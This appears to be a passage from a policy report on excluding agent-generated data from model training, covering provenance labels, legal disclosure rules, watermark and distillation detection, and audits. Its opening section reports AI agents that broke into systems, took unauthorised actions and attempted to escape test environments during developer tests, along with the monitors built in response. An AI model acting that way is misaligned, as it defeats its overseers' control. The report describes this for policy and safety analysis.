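Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which make a product more expensive to offer but still allow the company to sell it, whereas a pause or an exclusion removes a product from sale. One company's revision is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers find it easier to keep limits that only add expense.

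The training pauses that summer show that leading developers can give up some progress when they see a good enough reason. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Both companies said their reinforcement learning environments were part of the problem. This supports one of the main reasons for the exclusion, because many agents learn to act in these environments.

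But the companies responded by trying to make agent training safer rather than giving it up. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. These measures are burdens, but a company can bear them and still sell agents.

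The pauses also didn't test whether a developer could hold out for years. A company can keep selling its existing agents during a two-week pause in training new ones. Two close competitors paused in the same summer, so each risked less than it would have by stopping alone, and both could point customers to the incidents as an obvious reason. Even so, Nolan describes companies trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". An exclusion would be more predictable than a pause, but the developer would have to maintain it through long periods without an incident to remind anyone why it was adopted.

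A developer that isn't sure it can bear the cost could adopt the exclusion for one generation of models at a time and publish the conditions under which it would stop. For example, it might reconsider if its revenue fell below what it needs to train the next reasoner. This would be a weaker promise than a permanent one, but ending it under the published conditions would damage the developer's credibility less than breaking an unconditional promise.

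## Labels that record which data came from agents

A developer can label its own agents' logs when its staff create them, but for outside data it has to rely on what other people recorded. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that even developers' own reports on their models are often vague about where the training data came from. A company that buys synthetic mathematics text may be unable to find out whether an agent wrote any of it.

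A provenance label would help developers identify data that came from agents. It is attached to the data and records which model produced it, the setting in which the model worked and the sources it used. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text itself, and usually shows only that a certain generator wrote it. A dataset card describes a whole collection, so it doesn't separate agent runs from other data. Licences cover what people may do with data and don't record how it was made. A public notice that content is AI-made is useful to readers, but a developer can't tell from it whether the model was answering a question or working as an agent.

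### A label for one agent run

Suppose a user asks an agent how many ways there are to cover a board of 2 by 10 squares with dominoes. The agent runs on an invented model, Cedar 3, and has a Python interpreter. It writes a program to count the coverings of smaller boards, and the program returns 4 for the board of 2 by 3. Cedar lists the coverings by hand, finds only 3 and corrects the program, which then returns 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for the first five boards. Each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, so Cedar continues the pattern and reaches the answer, 89. The harness saves the run with this label:

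| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Producing model | Cedar 3, version of 2 June 2026 |
| Agent-trained | Yes, according to Cedar's developer |
| Harness and tools | Harness version 1.4, with a Python interpreter |
| Human share | A person wrote the question; nobody edited the run |
| Sources | The user's question |
| Permitted training uses | Any, if data made from the run keep this label |
| Signature | The harness operator's, covering the label and a fingerprint of the run |

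The fingerprint is a short code computed from the exact text, so that any change to the run produces a different code.

The label needs to give the exact model version because a developer may change a model without changing its name. It may also need to list more than one model. As *TrajectoryDB* (2026) explains, an agent can start sub-agents or split into parallel sessions, so a single run may form a tree that involves several models.

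The entry on agent training matters most for the exclusion, and it is the hardest for an outsider to fill in. A model's name is a poor guide, since Yandex's "base" model had already learned from agent interactions. Cedar's developer could publish whether each version was agent-trained, and every label could refer to that record. The entry should allow "unknown", because many developers won't publish anything.

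Recording the harness and tools helps distinguish a model working as an agent from the same model answering a question. It also helps identify agent training data that no model produced. Mind2Web, for example, contains people's demonstrations of about 1,000 web tasks. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, put it in the same format as agents' runs and trained agents on the combined data. A filter that checked only whether an agent-trained model had produced the data would let Mind2Web through, even though a model can learn from it to act step by step.

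A good label would mark which kind of evidence supports each entry, because some entries deserve more trust than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates facts that the software logged from judgements that someone made later and claims that an agent made about itself. A harness can log the model's name and the tool calls, but the human share is usually an estimate, and the entry on agent training relies on the developer's word.

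The added work and storage are fairly weak objections to these labels. The harness already has most of the information, and if a token takes about four bytes, a label of 1,000 bytes adds roughly 0.3% to one of the office runs described earlier. For a short mathematics answer, the label could be as long as the text, so it would be better to store the label once and give each record a reference to it.

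Privacy is a more serious problem, since work logs can contain customers' messages, unpublished code and passwords. But a label can identify a run by its fingerprint without including the run itself. The label can still reveal which company uses which model, and roughly for what. Companies could reduce this risk by leaving out exact times and project names.

### How the label gets lost

The domino run could reach another developer's model in three steps.

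1. A second invented model, Rowan, rewrites the run as a textbook explanation. Rowan has had no agent training. It explains that the right-hand end of the board holds either one upright domino or two flat ones, so the count for each board is the sum of the counts for the two shorter boards. The program, its bug and the correction have gone. Rowan's software saves the explanation as a new record with Rowan as the producer.
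2. A supplier adds the explanation to a dataset of 200,000, of which 30,000 began as agent runs. The dataset card calls them all "synthetic mathematics explanations". When the supplier exports the text without the other columns, any labels on individual records disappear.
3. A developer joins the explanations into long passages and trains a student on them. The student's weights hold no labels. Anyone who later collects the student's answers as training data will see the student as their origin.

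The important loss is the record of Cedar's involvement, which disappears at the summary, before anyone has made a false statement. Rowan wrote the explanation and isn't agent-trained, so a label that named only the immediate producer would be accurate but would omit Cedar.

Losing the label is probably harmless in this example. The explanation teaches nothing about recovering from a bug, and Rowan has replaced most of the wording that might have carried Cedar's tendencies. But the same pipeline could turn a software repair into one of Peng and colleagues' reading exercises, which teach agentic skill. So the pipeline shouldn't drop a label just because the new text doesn't look like a trajectory.

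### A rule for derived data

To preserve the label, whoever makes a new record has to combine the histories of everything it came from. Let $O(x)$ be the set of agent runs and agent-trained models in the history of record $x$. If a producer $p$ makes $x$ from sources $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

$$O(x) = O_p \cup O(s_1) \cup \dots \cup O(s_k).$$

Here $O_p$ contains $p$ if it is agent-trained, together with the current run if $p$ was working as an agent. Otherwise it is empty. Permissions work the other way round, because the new record may be used only in ways that every source allows:

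$$U(x) = U_p \cap U(s_1) \cap \dots \cap U(s_k),$$

where $U(s_i)$ is the set of uses permitted for source $s_i$, and $U_p$ is the set permitted for the producer's own contribution. For the domino explanation, $O_p$ is empty because Rowan isn't agent-trained, but $O(x)$ still contains Cedar and the original run.

A developer can then apply its chosen version of the exclusion. A developer that rejects only trajectories might accept the explanation if a separate test finds this kind of text harmless. One that wants nothing derived from agent runs would reject the explanation. A developer with the strictest policy would also reject solutions that an agent-trained model wrote without tools.

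Without a limit, the rule would spread the label to everything an agent influenced. Wang and colleagues distinguish content derived from a source, which transforms the source, from content influenced by it. If a teacher hears that Cedar's answer was 89 and writes an original proof, the proof isn't derived from Cedar's run, so it doesn't need a label from that run. Selection is harder to classify, because an agent-trained model might choose which human-written problems to keep without writing any text itself. In the deletion experiment described earlier, heavy filtering may have given the student a clue about the teacher. An extra entry for the model that selected the data would cover such cases.

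The rule also becomes useless if developers apply it to models in the same yes-or-no form. Almost every student would soon have an agent somewhere in its history. Amounts are more informative:

$$D_{\text{run}} = \sum_{x} n_x\,\mathbf{1}[O(x)\text{ contains an agent run}],$$

where $n_x$ is the number of tokens in record $x$ and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If all 200,000 explanations have 300 tokens, the dataset has 60 million tokens, of which 9 million came from agent runs. The student's developer could publish that total with the model, and labels on the student's own outputs could refer to it. This would replace a guess about the agentic share of the data with a count, although the count would treat a harmless explanation and a raw trajectory alike unless the developer listed them separately.

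A developer that wants the explanation without the label can give the original question to a model with no agent training and start again. That takes little work for a domino problem but would take much more for a subject in which agents had produced most of the good material.

### What existing formats cover

No existing format covers the whole label, but several cover large parts of it. PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides general terms for describing how one thing was made from another. In PROV, an "agent" is any person or program responsible for a step, not only an AI agent. The standard suits derived data such as summaries well because it can link each summary to its source.

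People still have to record those links. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary agent logs list events in order but rarely record which earlier result a later step used. The system it describes is designed to reconstruct these connections from filenames, identifiers and repeated values. For a first evaluation, the researchers marked 234 connections by hand in ten runs. Recording each source when an agent uses it would avoid much of this work.

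OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the model's provider, the model's name where available, and the agent's name and version. But the provider field may be wrong, because many companies offer their models through an interface that OpenAI designed. The system records messages only if operators opt in, which protects privacy. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August.

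The Agent Data Protocol is a format for agent training data. Each trajectory has an identifier, a sequence of actions and observations, and a free-form section for details such as the original dataset's address. The free-form section could name the model that produced the trajectory, but the format has no dedicated field for it. Song and colleagues converted 13 datasets to the format and released 1.3 million examples.

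That release also shows why a label on the whole dataset isn't enough. About nine-tenths of its examples come from Orca AgentInstruct and Synatra, which average 1.3 turns and 1 turn per example. Most of these examples are too short to contain a second action that depends on the result of the first. The software repairs in SWE-smith, which average 26.8 turns, are much closer to what the exclusion is meant to keep out, but they are a tiny part of the release.

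Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, is the most widely adopted of these. The *Croissant Format Specification*, published by the industry group MLCommons, uses PROV's terms and allows a history to be attached to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the domino explanation could keep its own label inside the dataset of 200,000. The format can also record permitted uses. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata when it announced version 1.1. The Open Data Institute puts the number on Hugging Face alone at more than 800,000, and *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS conference requires Croissant for new datasets.

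These figures don't show how many datasets have a useful history, because a valid Croissant file can describe the columns and leave out where their contents came from. MLCommons also says that Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, has adopted version 1.1. A record of who collected the pages helps, but it won't identify which pages agents wrote.

The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has the strongest protection against tampering. It attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a piece of media. The manifest must show whether a tool created the item or opened it for editing and, where content is involved, the type of source. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) also covers prompts and other inputs to a generator. The main specification reached version 2.3 in January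 2026.

C2PA's implementation guidance treats text as a format that can't hold an embedded manifest and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository, so someone who copies a paragraph into a dataset can easily leave the manifest behind. C2PA (2026) clarified in January that the core standard doesn't cover training permissions. An extension from another group, CAWG, lets a publisher permit, forbid or restrict training. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* found images with this extension at only one of the 502 publishers it tracks, IPTC itself, which had four.

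For code, the most common label is a line in the commit message that names an agent as co-author. The census of repositories described earlier relied on signs like this. The line is easy to search for, but anyone can type it, delete it or switch it off, and it doesn't show which parts the agent wrote.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a fuller record for code. It marks the contributor of each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can add the model's identifier and a link to the conversation. The identifier is optional, so a valid record may show only that some AI wrote lines 1 to 50. The format has no field for a signature. It explicitly leaves out the data that trained the model, so it can't show whether the model was agent-trained.

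Agent Trace is still an early draft. Its sample records give the version as 0.1.0, but its schema would reject that because it allows only two numbers in a version. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules team among the supporters. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the draft in the "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams.

Other projects are filling some of the gaps. The open-source tool agentdiff writes a signed record of the agent, model and lines for each commit, but it also stores part of the prompt, which some companies won't want in a repository. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a schema that links the record of which code an agent wrote to the record of the session that produced it.

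| Format | Model and version | Harness and tools | Human share | Sources | Permitted uses | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | General terms | General terms | General terms | Yes | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry | If available | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Agent Data Protocol | Free-form notes | Tool calls | No | Free-form notes | No | No |
| Croissant 1.1 | General terms | General terms | General terms | Yes | Yes | No |
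| C2PA | Optional | Partly | Partly | Yes | By extension | Yes |
| Commit line | Name, sometimes version | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent Trace | Optional | Optional | Four categories | Optional link | No | No |

None of them has a dedicated field for whether the model that produced the data was agent-trained. A developer could easily add one by putting the label's fields in Croissant, signing the file and linking it to the harness's own records. Getting every supplier to fill in the fields and carry them forward would be much harder.

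### Missing and false labels

Experience with dataset licences isn't encouraging. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, compared the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets with those shown on popular hosting sites. It reported that the sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and got it wrong more than 50% of the time. Licences are older and simpler than the label proposed here, and dataset makers have a legal reason to get them right.

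False labels may also be profitable. If developers that exclude agent training pay more for clean data, a supplier can earn more by dropping Cedar from the history of the domino explanation. A signature wouldn't prevent this, because it proves who made a statement and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the statement was true. It does give a cheated buyer someone to hold responsible. But signing is uncommon at present, since Wang and colleagues found no reports of it or other protection against tampering among the monitoring and provenance systems they compared.

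Software that reads the labels also needs a rule for handling any it can't check. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, points out that Croissant 1.1 lets a dataset's maker state conditions of use but doesn't specify how a program should evaluate them. A program that can't interpret a condition might refuse the dataset or ignore the condition, and the standard doesn't specify which is correct.

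Chernov's solution allows only five kinds of test: a minimum, a maximum, membership of a list, equality, and whether a value is present. A program that can't evaluate a condition has to refuse. He tried this on a real bioinformatics workflow, where it added 11.7 microseconds to a decision that took 119. A developer could use the same approach to accept a record only if the label is present and the number of agent runs in its history equals zero. The program would still accept a record whose label falsely showed zero agent runs.

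Applying that rule to all training data would exclude most of the web, because almost none of it has such labels. If a copy of a text was saved before agents were common, its date can serve as the label, so the main problem is recent unlabelled text. A sensible compromise is to accept some unlabelled text in early pretraining but require labels for purchased data and for everything in the last stages of training, where even a few thousand trajectories can make a difference. In early pretraining, the developer would then have to rely on detecting agentic text and on there being little of it.

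### What the law requires

Several laws require developers to disclose training data or mark AI-made content, but none of the main ones in the EU, California or China requires anyone to identify agentic data.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such labels. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template requires them to describe synthetic data, including which AI models generated it. A reader might recognise one of those models as an agent, but developers needn't say whether the model was using tools when it produced the data. The summary also describes the training data as a whole, so another developer couldn't use it to filter individual records.

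California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, the types of data, and whether the developer used synthetic data generation. A company that generated algebra solutions and one that generated a million software repairs could both answer yes to the last item. The headings in Anthropic's training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 are also too broad to distinguish these cases.

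The AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the results in a machine-readable way, with exceptions such as assistance with standard editing. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible notices on some AI-made content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the service provider's name or code and a number for the item. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

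These marks are too broad for the exclusion because they don't distinguish an AI-translated menu from an agent's working notes. A developer could use them to avoid all AI-made text, but it would lose a great deal of harmless material. The marks also apply to content that reaches the public, while many trajectories go directly from one company's servers to another's training set.

Legislators could add the missing information fairly easily by asking how many training tokens came from agent runs and which models produced them. Developers might object that their data mixtures are trade secrets. That is a reasonable objection to disclosing exact proportions, since competitors could copy a successful mixture, but a weaker one to disclosing whether a model had any agent training, which companies often advertise. A developer could publish a range, such as 1 to 10 billion tokens, and show the exact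 figures only to an auditor.

### Using labels to find agentic data

Labels that help one developer avoid agentic data could help another collect it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models for command-line agents, says that suitable trajectories are scarce and concentrated in a limited range of tasks and environments. A searchable label would make more of them easier to find. Good organisation can also help. Song and colleagues built the Agent Data Protocol to make agent training easier, and they report an average gain of about 20% over the base models.

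Labels could also help developers collect agentic data, which is a serious concern for supporters of the exclusion who mainly want to slow the field. But they probably help a developer avoiding the data more. That developer has to find nearly all of it, including trajectories that a supplier has rewritten as ordinary text. A developer building an agent needs only enough good trajectories, and it can already find public collections by name or generate its own.

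The label's design can increase that advantage. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* recommends that people who release trajectories also record failed tool calls, retries and changes to the environment, partly because failed branches may be the most useful part for training. Those details help in auditing a run, but a developer that only wants to exclude the run from its training data doesn't need them. A public label could omit them, along with any score for how well the agent did, and the operator could keep the full record private.

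## Detecting agentic data when there is no label

If a supplier removes the label from an agent's log, an outside auditor has only the text and the finished model to examine. Most available tests check for one named teacher model or dataset, but the developer excludes agentic data from any source.

### Finding out which model wrote a text

A watermark makes this possible when the developer of the writing model has added one. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key and the preceding tokens pick out a random "green" part of the vocabulary before each new token, and the software makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones gets the score

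$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a text has 300 tokens. Without a watermark, it should contain about 75 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If it contains 105, $z$ is 4, which happens by chance in roughly one unmarked text in 32,000. A developer that screened a million unmarked documents at that threshold would flag about 30 of them. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this test raises more false alarms than the formula predicts, so the true number would be somewhat higher.

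Newer watermarks don't favour any token on average. In *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the key and the preceding tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $v$. The software then picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave it. Over many contexts, each token appears as often as the model's probabilities imply, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $R_v$, which a detector can add up. On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the false-positive rate never exceeded the stated rate. In a multilingual test, the detector caught 63.3% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

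Watermarks are hard to detect in agent logs. A model can add a watermark only where it has a choice between plausible tokens, and code often leaves no choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text. Test results and file contents come from tools, so they carry no mark unless a marked model wrote them earlier. TextSeal can search for marked stretches inside a longer document, which should help with logs, where the model's reasoning alternates with tool output.

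The auditor also needs the key or the developer's help. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, independent researchers and some other organisations. A positive result means Claude probably processed the text, but doesn't show whether it was working as an agent or correcting someone's grammar. The detector can't identify text from another company's model, so an auditor who wants to cover ten developers needs ten detectors. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked text has nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one.

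Open-weight models leave a larger gap. The software that runs a model normally adds the watermark, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. The 3,000 office trajectories described earlier came from such a model.

### Traces of a teacher in its student

Watermarked text can leave a trace in a model trained on it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) called this radioactivity and designed tests for it, including one that uses the suspect model's weights.

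1. The auditor feeds the suspect marked text from the teacher, which need not be text the suspect trained on.
2. At each position, the auditor records the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next.
3. The auditor counts how many of these predictions are green, scoring each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once and skipping any that the suspect could have copied from earlier in the passage.

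The third step is essential. When the researchers skipped this kind of filtering in the version of the test that uses only a model's answers, models that had never seen marked text produced average p-values below $10^{-30}$, so an auditor would have accused an innocent developer with near certainty.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers. When 5% of this data was marked, the test that used the model's weights gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$, even though the auditor didn't know which texts the developer had used. When the auditor had only the model's answers, the test needed at least 10% of the data to be marked. A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which weakened the evidence but didn't remove it.

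These p-values are trustworthy only if the teacher applied the watermark one token at a time. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that otherwise a model never trained on the teacher's output may favor green tokens just because its language resembles the teacher's.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, report a much stronger test for auditors who can only ask the model questions. They compute how each of the suspect's answers would change the parameters of a small, clean model if that model trained on it, and average the results. They do the same for the teacher's answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys, then remove the directions that clean models have in common. If $m$ decoys match the suspect at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is

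$$p = \frac{1+m}{1000}.$$

If the real key beats every decoy, $p$ is 0.001. The team tried this on 1,200 students, across 24 architectures, trained on one teacher's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%. Training on an agent's mathematics solutions is close to this setup, so an auditor now has a reasonable chance of detecting it if the agent's developer cooperates.

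Using a mixture of teachers would reduce that chance considerably. The test did no better than guessing when 10% or less of the training examples were marked, and it caught over 90% of students only when about 75% were. If a developer drew equally on ten teachers with ten different keys, each would supply only 10% of the examples, and the test might miss all ten even though every example came from an agent. Having an unmarked model rewrite the examples would also replace many of the word choices that carry the signal.

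Later training can also make detection harder. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on clean reasoning text, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell to 1% under the easiest watermark setting, though a test with access to the weights and the original training examples still caught 82%. Further reinforcement learning did little to hide the trace. The auditor also has to guess the right subject, since questions about code or ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing about students that had learned from mathematics.

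A teacher can influence a student without supplying any text, by scoring the student's answers during reinforcement learning. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark students through those scores alone. The mark remains detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakens it. Searching the training text would not reveal this influence, so an auditor should ask which models scored the answers.

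### Marks in what an agent does

Paraphrasing changes words but usually leaves an agent's actions unchanged, so Meng, Gong and colleagues put the watermark in the actions (*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, 2026). In some trajectories, their method, ActHook, adds a secret phrase to the user's request and a harmless extra step to the agent's actions, such as listing a folder after creating a file. A model trained on these trajectories learns to take the extra step more often when the phrase appears. To test a suspect model, the auditor gives it tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often it takes the extra step.

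If the extra step normally appears in 5% of runs and the phrase raises this to 25%, the paper's formula shows that 38 queries are enough for a 1% false-positive rate and a 5% chance of failing to detect the mark. In experiments on mathematics, web search and software repair with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average AUC was 94.3 out of 100. AUC is the percentage chance that the test scores a randomly chosen marked case above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would give 50. The AUC stayed above 85 after the researchers filtered, paraphrased or summarised the trajectories.

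This mark suits the exclusion better than a text watermark does, because it identifies trajectories rather than any text a model wrote. But it works only if the dataset's makers inserted it and the auditor has their secret phrase. Most trajectories already in circulation have no such mark, and nobody can add one to copies that developers have already downloaded.

Other behavioural marks have had mixed results. Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Asking Back*, gave a teacher model distinctive ways of interacting with users and trained 63 student models on its replies. These traits transferred with a relative fidelity of 88.9% for Gemma students but only 45.2% for Qwen students. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) argues that marks made by slightly shifting the probabilities of an agent's choices tend to disappear in distillation.

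A positive result may also point to the wrong company. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if a watermark's key depends on situations that recur, someone who studies enough logs can learn the watermark's pattern and forge trajectories that carry it. An auditor who finds a watermark should look for supporting evidence, such as account records, before naming its source.

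### Testing for particular texts

Without a watermark, an auditor can try membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text. Models tend to assign higher probability to text in their training data. But the difference is usually small for a single record, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it shrinks as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions.

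Testing a whole dataset at once helps. If seen records score higher than unseen ones by an average of $d$ standard deviations, $n$ independent records give

$$z = d\sqrt{n}.$$

With $d = 0.05$, one record is useless, while 10,000 records give a $z$ of 5. But pooling records also magnifies any other difference between the two groups. If the suspected trajectories are slightly more repetitive than the comparison set, a model trained on neither could produce the same score. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) describes the related problem that training text and other text overlap so much that the signal is hard to isolate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a new benchmark intended to control for confounding differences at several stages of training.

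The auditor also needs the suspected text. In the 2024 radioactivity experiments, membership inference worked only when the auditor had both the exact texts and open access to the model. The method could help check whether a model was trained on a well-known public collection of trajectories, but it could not find a private one. Rewriting the data would weaken it further, since the model would have trained on different words.

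### Testing for a common ancestor

A developer might have started from a model trained on trajectories without training on any itself. The evidence for this is better if the auditor has both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting points. Under assumptions about their architecture and training, the method simulates alternative copies of each model that would be equally likely if the two were unrelated. It then checks whether the real pair is more similar than the copies are.

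The p-values are exact, so an auditor using a 1% threshold would wrongly link 1% of unrelated pairs. They are valid whatever the training data, so two independent models won't look related just because both trained on the same web pages. The test still works after long fine-tuning.

Those assumptions fail if a developer changes the architecture or deliberately disguises the weights. The paper offers another test for such cases, which can find individual parts of one model that came from another. For example, the test identified how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to create the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B. It can still work even if a developer has retrained individual layers.

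The question is much harder to answer without the weights. Two models may give similar answers because one descends from the other, because one learned from the other's outputs, or because both learned from a third model. An auditor applying the exclusion may not need to distinguish between the first two explanations if the suspected source is an agent. Failing to find an ancestor proves little about a model's training data, since a model trained from scratch, like Inkling, can still learn from an agent's outputs.

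### Testing for agentic data from anyone

An auditor who doesn't know which teacher to suspect can measure how well the model predicts agents' behaviour in general. The team behind *IQuest-Q1* did this while training its own model, using agent trajectories that it had kept out of the training data. The measure is bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $B$ is the length of the text in bytes and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a record of 1,000 bytes has 250 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one quarter, it costs 2 bits per token, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes lets an auditor compare models that split text into tokens differently.

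A model that reasons well may score well without having been trained on trajectories. Trajectories are full of code, error messages and explanations of bugs, and a model that understands software will predict these better. The auditor therefore needs a comparison model, ideally one with the same design and reasoning training but only text from before agents were common. That model could do worse on agent runs just because its training text predates the latest software, so it also helps to test both models on records of people debugging software from the same projects and months.

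The following scores are invented.

| Model | BPB on agent runs | BPB on people's debugging records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hazel | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Maple | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Hazel and Maple are both 0.10 better than the comparison model at predicting agent runs. Hazel is also 0.10 better on people's records, so its lead probably reflects a better general understanding of software. Maple is only 0.02 better on people's records, and the remaining 0.08 suggests that its training data included agent runs.

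Scoring should exclude tool outputs, because predicting them isn't part of the agent's task. Meng and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty peaks at the start of each action and falls once the action is chosen. Scoring those first tokens separately should therefore reveal more about learned agent habits than averaging over long stretches of code.

The tool-call format can also mislead the auditor. IQuest's model handled familiar formats well, but with an unfamiliar one it made 35 errors in a single long task by using the wrong tool names and parameters. A model may show no sign of agentic training in one format only because it is unfamiliar with that format, so the auditor should rewrite the test runs in several formats.

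The other general test is the brief adaptation used to measure the residual gap, with the clean model as a second comparison. The auditor should run it with demonstration sets of several sizes, because the ranking of Kimi-Dev's versions changed with the number of demonstration trajectories.

Neither test depends on a teacher's key, so mixing teachers doesn't defeat them. Paraphrasing also matters less if the actions remain. But neither test has an established error rate for this purpose. IQuest used bits per byte to track progress, which doesn't require a cut-off between clean and contaminated models. To set one, researchers would need to train many pairs of models with known amounts of agentic data, including pairs with none, and measure how much the scores vary by chance. They would also need models of different reasoning ability, or the cut-off would mostly separate strong models from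 weak ones.

### What an outside auditor could certify

How much an auditor can certify today depends mainly on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Strong evidence of training on a particular marked teacher, if its developer helps | Whether the model is clean |
| Weights | Whether tests link the model to named open-weight models; its performance as an agent after a stated adaptation | Unmarked data and unknown teachers |
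| Weights, training data and logs | Which training stages the records show; a limit on recognisable agent text | Agentic text in disguise; data the developer withheld |

With only the first kind of access, an auditor can catch some violations but can't certify compliance. With the last kind, an auditor can put an upper limit on the share of agent records in the corpus. If the auditor draws $n$ passages at random, in proportion to their length, and finds no agent records, then with 95% confidence such records make up less than about $3/n$ of the text. For 30,000 passages, that limit is 0.01%. If the checker recognises only 80% of agent records, the limit rises to 0.0125%.

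The auditor can reasonably check just a sample of the early pretraining data, but should check all the data from the last stages, where small amounts matter more. Even a complete check could miss recast trajectories, or habits passed on through innocent-looking text. The auditor would also need assurance that the developer had shown all its data. One way to test this is to repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of training from saved copies of the model and see whether the results match.

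An auditor with all this access could reasonably sign a statement with four parts: the training records show no reinforcement learning in tool environments; recognisable agent records make up less than 0.01% of the pretraining text, and a full check of the later stages found none; tests found no sign that the model descended from any of a list of named agents; and after a stated set of demonstrations, the model still scored below a named agent by a measured margin in specified harnesses. Even with these findings, an auditor could not honestly certify that the model had learned nothing from agents.

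## Limits on training with another developer's outputs

A developer that refuses to train agents would have less to filter and audit if the companies that sell agents could stop others from copying those agents. Some of these companies are trying hard to do this, to protect their lead and to keep dangerous abilities out of models with weaker safeguards.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the size and aims of each campaign.

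| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer-use agents, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

Moonshot and MiniMax made about 99% of the exchanges, so if Anthropic is right, its competitors mostly wanted the skills that the exclusion is meant to keep out. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is comparable to the trajectory data behind ROME. However, an agent run takes many exchanges, and each may repeat the whole conversation so far. If the estimate counts that repetition, the amount of distinct text was much smaller.

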